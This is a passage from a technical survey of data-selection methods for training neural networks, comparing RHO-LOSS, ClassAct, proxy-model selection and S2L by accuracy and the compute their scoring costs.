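A fixed reference model becomes misleading once the learner is better than it. Suppose the learner's loss on a difficult review is 1.0 and the reference model's is 2.5. The learner could still improve on this review, but its score is −1.5, so it ranks below G, where there is nothing left to learn. Selecting by this score with a weak reference model therefore misses examples that only a stronger model can learn.

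This isn't always fatal, since on Clothing-1M a reference model with 62% accuracy helped learners reach 72%. It could explain some of the failures, though, including the early plateau in the 2025 tests. Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, tried RHO-LOSS on half of JFT, a dataset of 300 million images. Their learner had about 15 times as many parameters as the reference model, and RHO-LOSS saved no updates at all. (Their own method, ClassAct, replaces the learner's loss with that of a second small model and did save some.)

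The exact formula requires updating the reference model, because its second term is the loss of a model trained on both the seen data and the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues tried this on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the updated version reached 60% accuracy in 13 epochs, compared with 18 for the fixed version. But only the fixed version reached 90%, which took 102 epochs.

There are two proposed reasons for keeping the reference model fixed instead of training it alongside the learner. First, if the learner accidentally trains on a mislabelled example and both models are updated, both losses on it fall a little, so the difference stays large and the example is selected again. With a fixed reference model, only the learner's loss falls, so the score falls too. Second, the selected data fill gaps in the learner's knowledge that the reference model may not share, and training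 on them makes the reference model worse. In a test with 20% of the labels wrong, the reference model's accuracy declined over time.

In *BLADE*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) keep the reference model current in a different way. Every so often they copy the learner's parameters into it, then train the copy for a few steps on validation data and selected training data. Each restart discards any drift, and the validation data keep giving the copy information that the learner lacks. They derive the same difference of losses without Bayes' rule. They start by seeking the weights on training examples that give the trained model the lowest possible validation loss, and turn the requirement that the model be fully trained into a penalty. The rate at which the penalised loss changes with an example's weight is then proportional to the reference model's loss minus the learner's. To reduce the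 penalised loss, training should put its weight where the learner's loss exceeds the reference model's by most. Two quite different derivations therefore produce the same score, which is some reason to trust its form.

### The score as a direction

The score also has a geometric meaning. A model with a million parameters is a point in a space with a million dimensions, and training moves it through that space. Evans and colleagues show that if the learner and the reference model are close together, the score is approximately:

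score ≈ (reference parameters − learner parameters) · (−gradient of the learner's loss on the example)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The first list points from the learner to the reference model, and the second points in the direction an update on the example would push the learner. The score is therefore high when training on the example moves the learner towards the reference model.

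Suppose the model has two parameters and the reference model lies one unit east of the learner. An update on E pushes the learner 1.7 units east and 0.5 north, one on F pushes it 0.1 east and 6 south, and one on G pushes it 0.01 east. Taking the dot product of each push with the path from the learner to the reference model keeps only the eastward part, which gives the table's scores of 1.7, 0.1 and 0.01. F has the longest gradient, so a ranking by gradient length would choose it, but nearly all of its push is southward, which doesn't bring the learner closer to the reference model.

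Evans and colleagues then consider reference models that are only one update ahead of the learner. If that update used a whole batch, an example's score is proportional to how well its gradient agrees with the batch's gradient. Mislabelled examples tend to disagree with the batch, so they score low. If the update used only the example itself, the score is proportional to the squared length of the example's gradient. This ranks examples in the same order as the gradient norm, so it no longer filters out mislabelled ones.

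The approximation requires the two models to be close, as they are just after a restart in BLADE. In RHO-LOSS, the reference model starts from its own random parameters and usually has a different architecture, so there is no path between the two models in this sense, and the approximation serves only as an intuition.

### Does the reference model need held-out data?

If the reference model has trained on an example, its loss may be low only because it memorised the label. Suppose it trains on F, from the one-update cases, for long enough to fit the wrong label. Its loss on F drops from 3.9 to 0.1, so F's score rises from 0.1 to 3.9 and F goes to the top of the ranking.

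Chen and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for methods that pick examples whose gradients match the average gradient of the batch. In a batch of 128, each example contributes 1/128 of the average, so part of its agreement with the batch is agreement with itself. That part is always positive, and largest for examples with long, noisy gradients. Their method removes it by comparing each example with the average of the other 127. Using the full average, with everything else unchanged, lowered the method's mean accuracy on the four tasks from 56.5% to 53.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced 20% of the training responses with answers to other prompts, the corrupted responses made up 3.6% of their method's selection, compared with 27.5% for a standard matching method and 43.6% for selection by loss.

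That is the effect of a single update, but a reference model that trains for many epochs can memorise far more, so the scores that Xu and colleagues examined in *UNSEEN* bunched together. To address this, they used four models that score only images they haven't trained on, extending the two-half arrangement of Mindermann and colleagues.

A model trained on a quarter of the data is also weaker, and the weakness alone might spread the scores out. To check, Xu and colleagues trained the same four models but let each score only the images it had trained on. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-100 after removing the lowest-scoring part of the data:

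| Scoring models | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on all the data, scoring the same data | 76.73 | 72.21 |
| Four models, each scoring the quarter it trained on | 76.83 | 73.22 |
| Four models, each scoring the quarters it did not train on | 78.24 | 74.56 |

When 30% of the data is removed, little or none of the gain comes from using weaker reference models. At 50%, less than half does. The rest comes from using data the reference models haven't seen. The evidence at 70% is unclear, because the paper gives both 62.23 and 67.90 for the last method, and the second method's 65.08 lies between them. Reference models can also be too weak. Splitting the data into 20 parts instead of four lowered accuracy at 50% removal from 74.56 to 72.11. With all their refinements, Xu and colleagues removed 30% of ImageNet and reached 73.55%, against 73.61% for the full dataset.

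The four small training runs together take as much training as one full run, so scoring images with models that haven't seen them takes no more training than ordinary scoring. But these experiments rank images by a single loss and keep the hardest. They show that scores are more informative when computed on unseen data, and only suggest that the same holds for a difference of two losses.

Held-out data made no difference in a much larger experiment. Evans and colleagues trained one reference model on held-out JFT images and another on the same images as the learner. With ClassAct, each reference model reduced the learner's updates by 18%. The reference models had only 5.6 million parameters, and the experiment covered only three epochs of roughly 150 million images, about a fifth of them mislabelled. A model that small could hardly have memorised many labels in so few passes. Held-out data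 therefore probably matters when the reference model is large enough, or sees the data often enough, to memorise the errors.

Another option is to use a reference model that someone else has already trained. Deng and colleagues used CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, which can classify images from the class names alone. CLIP classified only 41.6% of CIFAR-100 correctly, yet their method reached 52.5% accuracy in 53 epochs, while RHO-LOSS took 77. The choice of reference model doesn't explain the improvement, because their method took 52 epochs when they replaced CLIP with the reference model from RHO-LOSS. Unlike RHO-LOSS, their method averages the learner's predictions over a range of plausible parameter values. Without that range, their formula reduces to a constant times the ordinary difference of losses, which ranks examples the same way.

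Their method doesn't require holding out or splitting any data, but it depends on CLIP having learned something relevant to the task, and they warn that it may fail where CLIP performs poorly.

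## When does selection cost more than it saves?

Using a ready-made reference model such as CLIP removes one cost of selection, because somebody else has already trained the model. A learnability score has up to four costs:

- training the reference model
- running the reference model over every candidate
- running the learner over every candidate
- storing the scores

Storage hardly matters for losses, since a billion four-byte losses fit in 4 GB. The other three sources of overhead are forward and backward passes. The backward pass in an update takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so Evans and colleagues count an update as three forward passes. Scoring an example therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on it, and scoring ten candidates to pick one takes over three times as much as the update that follows.

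### A data map has to serve at least two runs

The table below measures compute in ordinary training runs on the full dataset. A data map takes 1 run, and each model trained on the chosen third adds 0.33.

| Models trained on the chosen third | Total with the map | Total on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 5 |

A dataset map takes more computation than it saves on the first training run, but gives a net saving from the second run onward. Swayamdipta and colleagues call the computation needed for a map "reasonable", which is fair if the aim is to find wrong labels. If the aim is to save computation, a second run is necessary. There often is one, because people usually try several learning rates before they settle on a model.

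Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*, give a general rule for this arithmetic. With the selection cost measured in full training runs, selection saves computation when:

selection cost < 1 − share of the training tokens still used

Making a data map takes as much compute as one full training run, while training on the selected examples saves 0.67 of a run. A map used once therefore takes more compute than it saves. If two runs share the map, its compute falls to 0.5 of a run for each, which is less than each saves.

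Scores that need less training come closer to saving as much compute as they use. The forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 settled after 75 of 200 epochs, or 0.375 of a run, which is slightly more than the 0.30 of a run saved by removing 30% of the images. The rougher ranking after 25 epochs takes 0.125 of a run and would give a net saving on the first run, provided that it picks images as well as the settled one.

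A random subset also meets the rule, as Luo and colleagues point out, so meeting it is no achievement in itself. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning*, a 2023 paper on drawing fresh random subsets during training, reports that choosing a random subset of CIFAR-10 took about a thousandth of a second. A slower selection method has to justify its extra computation with better accuracy. On WinoGrande, making one map and then training on the ambiguous third took a third more computation than ordinary training. Accuracy was one point lower in-distribution but 1.6 points higher out-of-distribution. Training on a random third took a quarter as much computation as the mapping and training together, but its in-distribution accuracy was 5.4 points lower than that of training on the ambiguous third.

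### When the model reads each example once

All of this assumes that a model sees each example several times. If pretraining uses each example only once, there is no record from epoch to epoch, so the losses have to be computed by running saved checkpoints over the whole corpus. When the corpus is the size of the text the learner will use, each pass takes a third of the compute of a training run, so ten checkpoints take about 3.3 runs. Producing the checkpoints takes another run unless they already exist. If the corpus is twice that size, the passes alone take about 6.7 runs.

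No amount of pruning can recover that. Even if pruning removes 90% of the data, the rule leaves only 0.9 of a run for scoring, enough for two checkpoints. These figures assume a scoring model as large as the learner, and a smaller one reduces them roughly in proportion to its size.

Some pretraining repeats its data because specialised text is scarce. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trains models on PubMed (biomedical papers) and Caselaw (court decisions), and compares repetition counts including 8, 12 and 32. Training on a document 12 times produces a loss trajectory for it as a by-product. An online method could use that trajectory later in the same run, but an offline method would have to wait for the run to finish before choosing any examples.

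### The break-even point for learnability scores

An online method pays for scoring at every step, so its arithmetic is different. Evans and colleagues give the condition under which selection is compute-positive, meaning cheaper than training on randomly drawn data once scoring and the reference model count too:

(3F_learn + r·F_act)·b + 3F_ref < 3F_learn

F_learn and F_ref are the compute needed for one forward pass through the learner and the reference model. F_act is the compute needed to score one candidate, r is the number of candidates scored for each example used, and b is the share of updates the learner still needs.

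The right side is the compute for one ordinary update. On the left, the bracket is the compute for an update and the scoring before it, multiplied by b because the learner does this b times as often. The last term is the compute for training the reference model, spread over the updates of the ordinary run, assuming that the reference model trains on as many examples as the ordinary run.

Now suppose that the reference model is free and the learner scores its own candidates, so that F_act equals F_learn. Dividing by F_learn gives:

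b < 3 / (3 + r)

With r = 2, b must be below 0.6, so selection has to save more than 40% of the updates. With r = 10, b must be below 0.23, so it has to save more than 77%.

Mindermann and colleagues used r = 10 and reported their speedups in epochs. If b is the number of epochs RHO-LOSS needed divided by the number random order needed, then 13b/3 is a rough estimate of RHO-LOSS's computation relative to random order, excluding the computation for the reference model.

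| Dataset and target accuracy | b | Estimated computation (random order = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M, 69% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| CoLA, 75% | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| CINIC-10, 77.5% | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels switched, 75% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| SST-2, 90% | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 52.5% | 0.58 | 2.5 |

Only the first two rows save computation. On the other five, RHO-LOSS roughly halves the updates and roughly doubles the arithmetic. It also reached a higher final accuracy on all of them, which this estimate doesn't include. The result also depends heavily on the target accuracy. On Clothing-1M, random order reached 60% accuracy in two epochs and RHO-LOSS in one, so b was 0.5 and selection would have more than doubled the computation needed to reach 60%.

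The formula also explains Evans and colleagues' worst result. RHO-LOSS with r = 2 saved no updates on JFT, so b was 1. A forward pass took 17.6 billion operations in the learner and 1.3 billion in the reference model. In billions of operations, the left side is 52.8 for the update, 37.8 for scoring two candidates with both models, and 3.9 for training the reference model, or 94.5 in total, and the right side is 52.8. RHO-LOSS therefore used 79% more computation than random order to reach the same accuracy. Most of the excess came from scoring candidates with the learner, which a smaller reference model can't reduce.

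### Operations and hours

Counting operations can still give a misleading estimate of training time. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) tests batch selection methods for models that learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from non-matching ones. The selector that needed the fewest epochs added less than 3% to the arithmetic, but took about 11% longer than random batches to reach the target accuracy, because organising the selection on the CPU added about 8 milliseconds to each step. A simpler selector needed 23 fewer epochs than random batches and finished 15% sooner.

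The paper on repetition counts has a similar discrepancy. It compares using small models to narrow down how often a larger model should repeat its data with always trying 8, 12 and 32 repetitions. Using small models took an estimated 4.7% less compute by the standard formula for training operations, but 11.1% more recorded GPU-hours (361 against 325).

### Fixed hours on one machine

Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS by giving every method the same number of training hours and comparing the finished models. To make runs on different machines comparable, they timed an update on one reference machine and multiplied by the number of updates.

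Kaddour and colleagues also corrected for the learning rate schedule. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards zero, and a model tends to reach its best accuracy only once the rate gets there. Suppose a baseline is due to finish after 100 epochs and a new method matches its final accuracy at epoch 50. This doesn't establish a twofold speedup, because the baseline might have done as well in 50 epochs if its schedule had ended there. They therefore made every schedule finish exactly when the time budget ran out. They found unfair schedules in several earlier papers, including the one that introduced selective backprop, a method that trains mostly on the examples with the highest current loss.

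Each model was a version of BERT with 120 million parameters, trained from scratch to fill in missing words in C4, a large collection of web text, and then fine-tuned on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tasks. The scores below are averages over three seeds.

| Method | GLUE, 6 h | GLUE, 12 h | GLUE, 24 h | SuperGLUE, 6 h | SuperGLUE, 12 h | SuperGLUE, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
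| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 58.7 |

On GLUE, both methods were clearly worse than random batches after 6 hours. After 24 hours the gap was about half a point, which is within the noise (the baseline's standard deviation was 1.1). The SuperGLUE differences were mostly noise throughout. In 12-hour runs on three text collections, neither method reached a lower validation loss than random batches.

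In these runs, Kaddour and colleagues counted only the learner's scoring as overhead for RHO-LOSS. They left out the training of the reference model, which had the same architecture as the learner, and the reference model's pass over the data. They scored two candidates for each example trained on (r = 2), which had worked best when they tried ratios of 2, 3, 4 and 10. By the three-pass estimate, this leaves time for only about 60% as many updates as the baseline gets.

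A second version of the 12-hour experiment tested whether scoring time was the only problem by letting each method make as many updates as the baseline, however long selection took. RHO-LOSS used r = 10, as in the original paper, and took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training. The three-pass estimate was 4.3 times, so scoring was slower in practice than estimated. To break even on that machine, RHO-LOSS would have had to cut the number of updates to less than a fifth. Its validation loss was slightly better than the baseline's (2.19 against 2.21), but its GLUE score was lower (77.2 against 77.8). Selective backprop took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary training and scored 77.9 on GLUE, practically the same as the baseline.

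On this task, the selected batches were hardly better than random ones, even when the computation needed to select them wasn't counted. This is strong evidence against using RHO-LOSS to pretrain a small BERT on C4, but weaker evidence about other uses, because the test covered only one corpus and one training budget and took its value of r from image experiments. Kaddour and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to much longer runs, and that they didn't study fine-tuning or images. Their 24-hour BERT was at least a respectable model, scoring about two points below the original BERT on GLUE.

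### Parallel scoring, reuse and noisier data

Mindermann and colleagues anticipated the objection that selection takes too much compute. They chose to report epochs instead of hours because scoring is easy to spread over many machines. Ordinary training is harder to spread because larger batches eventually stop helping, so a lab with spare machines can use them to score candidates. Scoring also tolerates low-precision arithmetic, which can make a forward pass around ten times faster than an update, instead of three times. Measured in hours, the limit at r = 10 then rises from 0.23 to 0.5, which would bring most of the smaller datasets in the table to about break-even or better.

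Evans and colleagues built a system in which separate machines score the candidates while the learner trains. Training runs as fast as it does on random data, even when the scoring models are as large as the learner. This saves time but uses more computation. In one experiment with images and captions, large scoring models saved 51% of the updates but raised the total computation by 163%. That makes sense for a lab that is short of time and has machines to spare. However, the free-selection test, which is the ideal case of parallel scoring, still showed no gain in GLUE scores.

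Reusing the reference model reduces at least part of the compute that selection adds. On Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues trained one reference model for 37 times fewer steps than each learner and used it for 40 runs, so each run's share of its training was negligible. On the smaller image datasets, a single small network with 21 times fewer parameters than a ResNet-18 sped up the training of seven larger architectures, with one exception on CIFAR-10. They also used this network for their whole hyperparameter search. Since the reference model never changes, researchers can publish its losses with the dataset, and others can use them without running the model.

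However, reuse doesn't reduce the compute the learner needs to score examples. The limits of 0.6 and 0.23 already leave out the reference model's compute, so they stay the same however many later runs reuse it. Reuse saves more with offline methods, because selection happens once and each later run trains on less data.

Stored scores can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues list changes in the model, target task, data pool or stage of training as reasons to recheck them. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) argues that the best subset also depends on how much training the model will get. It justifies the compute its own search uses on the grounds that many later runs can share the result, but if the best subset does depend on the amount of training, those runs should have similar training budgets.

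The third reply is that real web data is noisier than the usual benchmarks. The RHO-LOSS results support this, since b fell from 0.49 to 0.44 when Mindermann and colleagues switched 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, though 0.44 is still far above 0.23. On Clothing-1M, whose labels come straight from the web, b was 0.07. But that is only one dataset, and RHO-LOSS saved nothing on JFT, where about a fifth of the labels are wrong.

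### Fine-tuning on one budget

More recent tests count selection as part of the training budget, as Kaddour and colleagues did. Most of them compare scores other than learnability, so they are better evidence about the overhead of selection than about RHO-LOSS itself.

The largest is by Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. They fine-tuned more than 600 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing the data for each target task from a general collection of instructions. Their four selection scores were:

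- overlap in words with examples of the target task
- similarity to those examples according to a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers
- perplexity, a rescaled version of a language model's loss
- LESS, which compares the gradient of each candidate with the gradient on the target task

Word overlap needs almost no computation. Perplexity took about 35 times as many operations as embeddings, and LESS about 190 times as many.

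When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS gave the best results, followed by perplexity. When they also counted selection, word overlap and embeddings did best for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS and perplexity caught up only at 70 billion, where a 7-billion model did the scoring. From fitted curves, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity is worth its compute when the learner is about 5 times larger than the scoring model, and LESS when it is about 10 times larger. LESS needs a much smaller scoring model because computing a gradient for every candidate takes as much arithmetic as training on every candidate. With a scoring model the size of the learner, selection would take as much compute as a full epoch of training.

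They also spread the compute for LESS over several target tasks, since the candidates' gradients only have to be computed once. With a 7-billion-parameter model doing the scoring, LESS matched the best of the methods that use less compute at 10 tasks and beat them at 20. Few people fine-tune 20 specialised models from one collection, though a large company might.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* reports a more favourable result for selection. Its method takes the gradients it needs from the training batch, so it has no reference model to train, and it processes examples 5% more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning. It reached the final accuracy of training on the whole batch after 57% of the steps and 60% of the time. A faster method in the same comparison took 51% of the time but ended half a point lower. The 60% figure may overstate the benefit of selection, for the reason Kaddour and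 colleagues gave: an ordinary run scheduled to end at 60% of the time might have done nearly as well.

### Pretraining on one budget

In pretraining, the overhead of selection depends heavily on how it is computed. *OPUS* (2026) selects text at every step by comparing gradients. A direct implementation would run more than 3.5 times slower than training on random data, while a version that compresses the gradients and computes them during ordinary training adds 4.7% overhead.

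Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, found a much larger overhead when they ran *OPUS* on a small language model with 124 million parameters. Ordinary training on 33.6 billion tokens took 28.8 GPU-hours, and they estimate that *OPUS* would take 209. MATES, which trains a separate BERT to predict how much each document will help, would take 76.8. With the budget fixed at the cost of ordinary training, both ended with a higher loss on a set of benchmark questions than the model trained on random text:

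| Method | Loss at about 28.8 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Random text | 3.519 |
| MATES | 3.573 |
| *OPUS* | 3.625 |

The two figures for *OPUS* are hard to reconcile. Fan and Jaggi were testing a competitor to their own method and may have engineered it less carefully. Fixed overheads also take up a larger share of the computation for a small model. This is certainly true of MATES, where selection took 21.7% of the computation for a model with 410 million parameters and 11.5% for one with a billion, according to figures Luo and colleagues collected from its paper. At the larger size, MATES matched the performance of random selection with 43.3% of the computation, including selection. *BLISS* (2025), which also counts its warm-up and selection in the total, reports that its selection stage takes less computation than that of MATES but more memory.

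Fan and Jaggi's own method, DAiSy, never runs the language model on text it discards. A small embedding model first turns every document into a list of numbers. During training, a linear formula learns to predict from those numbers how well a document's gradient will agree with the gradient on a target set. The formula is trained on gradients from documents the language model is already training on. This adds about 5.6% to the number of operations. The overhead in GPU-hours was larger, ranging from 13% when DAiSy chose among twice as much text as it used to 51% when it chose among 64 times as much.

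DAiSy did save more computation than its selection required. When it selected a quarter of the candidate text, it reached the final benchmark loss of ordinary training with 7.6 times fewer tokens. But its target set consisted of training questions from the same benchmarks, so it favoured text that resembled the test. When Fan and Jaggi used a sample of ordinary web documents as the target, DAiSy did no better than random text on the benchmarks and slightly worse on web text. It helped again when the target was high-quality educational pages. The gains therefore came from steering the model towards particular kinds of text, which took little computation.

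The gain also shrank when the supply was limited to 10 billion tokens, so that ordinary training read each document 3.36 times. Some versions of DAiSy repeatedly selected the same small set of documents and overfitted to them. Selection needs more data than training will use, and scoring all of it takes a lot of compute.

Comparing token counts can hide the computation needed to score that surplus. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) continues training a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on new text. With a billion selected tokens, its method beat a baseline trained on 10 billion. The paper warns that this doesn't establish a saving in computation. A run of the method on 4 billion tokens took 107.5 GPU-hours for training and 76.5 for selection, while the baseline took 271.4 in total. That run therefore used 60% fewer tokens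 than the baseline but only 32% fewer GPU-hours.

Selection can also save compute without any loss history or reference model. Luo and colleagues cite D4, a method that removes near-duplicate documents and spreads the rest more evenly over topics. With D4, a language model reached the baseline's loss in about 20% fewer updates, which saved roughly 4,300 GPU-hours. Computing the embeddings took 888 GPU-hours, so the net saving was about 3,400.

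## Can a small model score data for a large one?

Selecting data adds computation mainly because models must process examples that the large model never trains on. A small model can process them with far fewer operations. But different examples may be difficult for it, or it may fail to learn some that the large model could, so the data it selects may not suit the large model.

### Selection via proxy

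In 1994 David Lewis and Jason Catlett used a simple classifier to pick training examples for a slower one. Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *Selection via Proxy*. On CIFAR-10, their large network, a ResNet-164, takes about 4 hours to train and reaches 5.1% error, while a ResNet-20 takes about half an hour and reaches 7.6%. They trained the ResNet-20 on all 50,000 images, kept the half that it had forgotten most often, and trained a new ResNet-164 on that half. Its error was almost the same as when trained on all the images. The whole procedure took 2 hours and 20 minutes, which they report as 1.6 times faster than training the ResNet-164 on everything.

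The small run takes about an eighth of the time of the large one, and training the large model on half of the images takes half the time. The total is 0.625 of an ordinary run, a speedup of 1.6. A data map made with the large model itself can't save time until its second use, whereas this method saved time on the first. Stopping the ResNet-56 after 50 of its 181 epochs raised the speedup to 1.8, but the error of the ResNet-164 rose to 5.4%.

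Small networks worked because they ranked the images much as the large one did. Rankings by forgetting count correlated about as well between networks of different depths as between two runs of the same network. Kwok and colleagues found that many images differ in average difficulty from network to network, but the noise in a single run is probably large enough to hide those differences.

The method didn't work on every dataset. On ImageNet, Coleman and colleagues couldn't remove a significant share of the images without raising the error of a ResNet-50. On a set of 3 million Amazon reviews with five-star ratings, the selected data did no better than random data. Selecting with the large network failed too, so the failures weren't due to the small models. On a simpler set of reviews, labelled only positive or negative, a very basic text classifier trained in less than 10 minutes on a CPU,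 while the large network took 16 hours and 40 minutes on a GPU. Removing 20% of the reviews raised the error by 0.1 percentage points and cut the total time to 13 and a half hours.

"Selection via Proxy" reports a headline speedup of 41.9 times, but this covers only the time spent choosing which reviews to label in active learning. The speedup is relative to a baseline that retrains the large network in every round of labelling.

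### ClassAct

RHO-LOSS can use a small reference model, but the learner still has to run on every candidate. Evans and colleagues avoid this in ClassAct by adding a third model, the online model, which has the same design as the small reference model. The method works as follows:

1. Train the small reference model.
2. Start the learner and the online model from random parameters.
3. Draw a batch of candidates at random, and score each one by the online model's loss minus the reference model's loss.
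4. Draw half of the candidates, with probabilities proportional to e^score.
5. Update both the learner and the online model on that half, then return to step 3.

The score uses the online model's loss in place of the learner's. It can do so because both models train on the same selected examples in the same order. If the learner has already trained on many images of a certain kind, so has the online model, and its loss on them has probably fallen too.

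Step 4 favors high-scoring examples less strongly than taking the top scores would. Reviews E, F and G from the earlier example scored 1.7, 0.1 and 0.01. If ClassAct drew one of the three, it would pick E with a probability of 72%, F with 15% and G with 13%.

Evans and colleagues tested replacing the learner's loss with that of a small online model. They trained on half of JFT, with a learner of 86 million parameters (ViT-B) and a reference model of 5.6 million (ViT-Ti). RHO-LOSS, which uses the learner's own loss, saved no updates in this setting. ClassAct, which uses a ViT-Ti online model instead but is otherwise the same, saved 18%. A plausible reason is that the online model has the same capacity as the reference model and so can't become much better than it, whereas a large learner can.

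### How small can the scoring models be?

In their main experiment, Evans and colleagues trained a ViT-L, an image classifier with 304 million parameters, for three epochs on all of JFT. They scored two candidate images for every one used in training. Their baseline was the same model trained on randomly drawn images, and they counted how many fewer updates the model needed with selection to reach the baseline's best accuracy.

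Their formula for total computation includes the scoring passes of both small models and the training of the reference model, but it leaves out the online model's updates. These take three forward passes for each image the learner trains on. The last two columns below are estimates from the published operation counts, with and without these updates.

| Scoring models | Operations per forward pass (billions; the learner needs 61.6) | Learner updates saved | Total computation by their formula (random order = 1) | Total with the online model's updates |
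|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 17.6 | 31% | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| ViT-Ti | 1.3 | 26% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Smallest tested | under 0.1 | 16% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

ViT-B scorers reduce the learner's updates the most, but scoring takes more computation than this saves. ViT-Ti scorers use nearly 50 times fewer operations than the learner and keep most of the reduction in updates, for a net saving of about 20%. The smallest scorers take almost no computation, but the learner then needs more updates than with larger scorers. Evans and colleagues report savings of up to 25%, and a scorer between ViT-Ti and the smallest in size may account for the difference.

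Leaving out the online model's updates hardly matters for a ViT-L learner, but it changes the result for a ViT-B. With ViT-Ti scorers, the reported saving in computation for the ViT-B is 3%, and counting the updates turns it into an increase of about 3.5%. ClassAct therefore needs a learner far larger than its scorers, since one that used about 14 times as many operations as a scorer wasn't large enough.

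An ordinary run with a shorter schedule might also have matched the baseline's accuracy, an objection Kaddour and colleagues raised to many speedups. Evans and colleagues partly answer it by training the ViT-L on randomly selected images with a range of compute budgets. ClassAct with ViT-Ti or ViT-S scorers used less total computation at every budget.

Shrinking the scorers works much less well when the score is the reference model's loss alone, with low losses preferred. This rule gave reasonable gains with a ViT-B but did far worse with a ViT-S or ViT-Ti. A tiny model has a high loss on mislabelled images and on images that are too difficult for it. Suppose its loss on a correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird is 4.0. The photograph then ranks near the bottom by reference loss, with the labelling errors. If the online model's loss is 4.2, the learnability score is 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2,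 so ClassAct will still sometimes pick the photograph. Subtracting one small model's loss from another's probably cancels much of the difficulty that comes from their size.

### Training the reference model in parallel

ClassAct requires a finished reference model before the main run starts. Evans and colleagues also tried training the reference model alongside the learner. They trained it on every candidate, not only the selected ones, and with twice the learning rate so that it would stay ahead of the learner. With ViT-Ti scorers and a ViT-B learner, this saved 17% of the updates, compared with 18% when the reference model was trained beforehand.

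The paper reports a total saving of 2%, which is roughly what its formula gives for two candidates per image trained on. But this run drew ten candidates for each image the learner trained on. The reference model trained on all ten, at 3.9 billion operations each, and the online model scored all ten. By the published counts, the run used about 70% more computation than random order. With a ViT-L learner, the same arrangement would match random order's computation if it saved 23% of updates, so it might just reduce the total there.

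### Sampling from clusters of loss curves

*SmallToLarge (S2L)* applies the same economy to offline pruning, for language models that researchers fine-tune on a specialised subject. It uses whole loss trajectories instead of a single score:

1. Fine-tune a small language model on the dataset, and record the loss of every example at regular intervals.
2. Group the resulting curves into 100 clusters with K-means.
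3. Go through the clusters from smallest to largest. Take an equal share of the remaining places from each one at random, or the whole cluster if it is too small to fill its share.

With a budget of 90 examples and clusters of 10, 100 and 890, S2L would take 10, 40 and 40 examples. A random subset would include about one example from the smallest cluster. S2L therefore favours rare kinds of example without ranking examples by difficulty, which avoids the main weakness of hardest-first selection.

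The clusters seem to reflect the content of the examples. In MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics questions with worked solutions, clusters from a model with 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) tended to contain one topic each. They mixed topics less than clusters based on the internal activations of a fully fine-tuned model with 2.7 billion parameters.

The paper also offers a proof that examples with similar loss curves have similar gradients, so that a few can represent the rest of their cluster. The argument runs as follows. Suppose two examples' curves on the small model differ by at most ε, and each example's curve on the large model differs from its curve on the small one by at most δ. Then the two curves on the large model differ by at most ε + 2δ. If each loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, the gap between the two gradients should satisfy:

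gradient gap ≤ (2(ε + 2δ) + 2CD²) / d

C limits how sharply the losses curve, D is the farthest the parameters move from their starting point, and d is the distance between two points on the training path.

This bound is weaker than it looks. Two points within D of the start are at most 2D apart, so the bound can't fall below C × D, even for two examples with identical curves. The last step of the proof also has a gap, because a loss curve only reflects the part of the gradient along the path the model takes. If training moves the parameters due east, an example that pushes them one unit east and five north can have the same curve as one that pushes them one unit east and five south, though their gradients point in very different directions. Real training paths turn often, so loss curves should reflect more of the gradient in practice, but the case for the method rests on experiments.

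### Eleven percent of the data, all of the updates

In the best-known result, Pythia-410M trained on 30,000 MathInstruct examples selected by S2L (11% of the dataset) slightly outperformed the same model trained on all 262,040. The model used to score the examples was about one-sixth the size. However, both training runs had the same number of updates, so each selected example was used about 26 times, compared with three times in the full run. S2L reduced the amount of data needed, which saves storage, but it did not reduce training computation.

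A second set of experiments kept the number of epochs fixed, so training on half of the data took half as many updates. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

| Learner | Share of data | Share of updates | S2L | Random subset | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 19% | 100% | 57.3 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 50% | 50% | 65.4 | not reported | 65.2 |
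| Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 50% | 50% | 48.2 | not reported | 50.4 |

Llama-2-7B did worse only because of one test, on simultaneous equations, where accuracy fell from 50.2% to 31.9%. It was slightly ahead over the other five. The missing figures for random halves are a more serious problem, because a random half of a large, repetitive dataset might do nearly as well.

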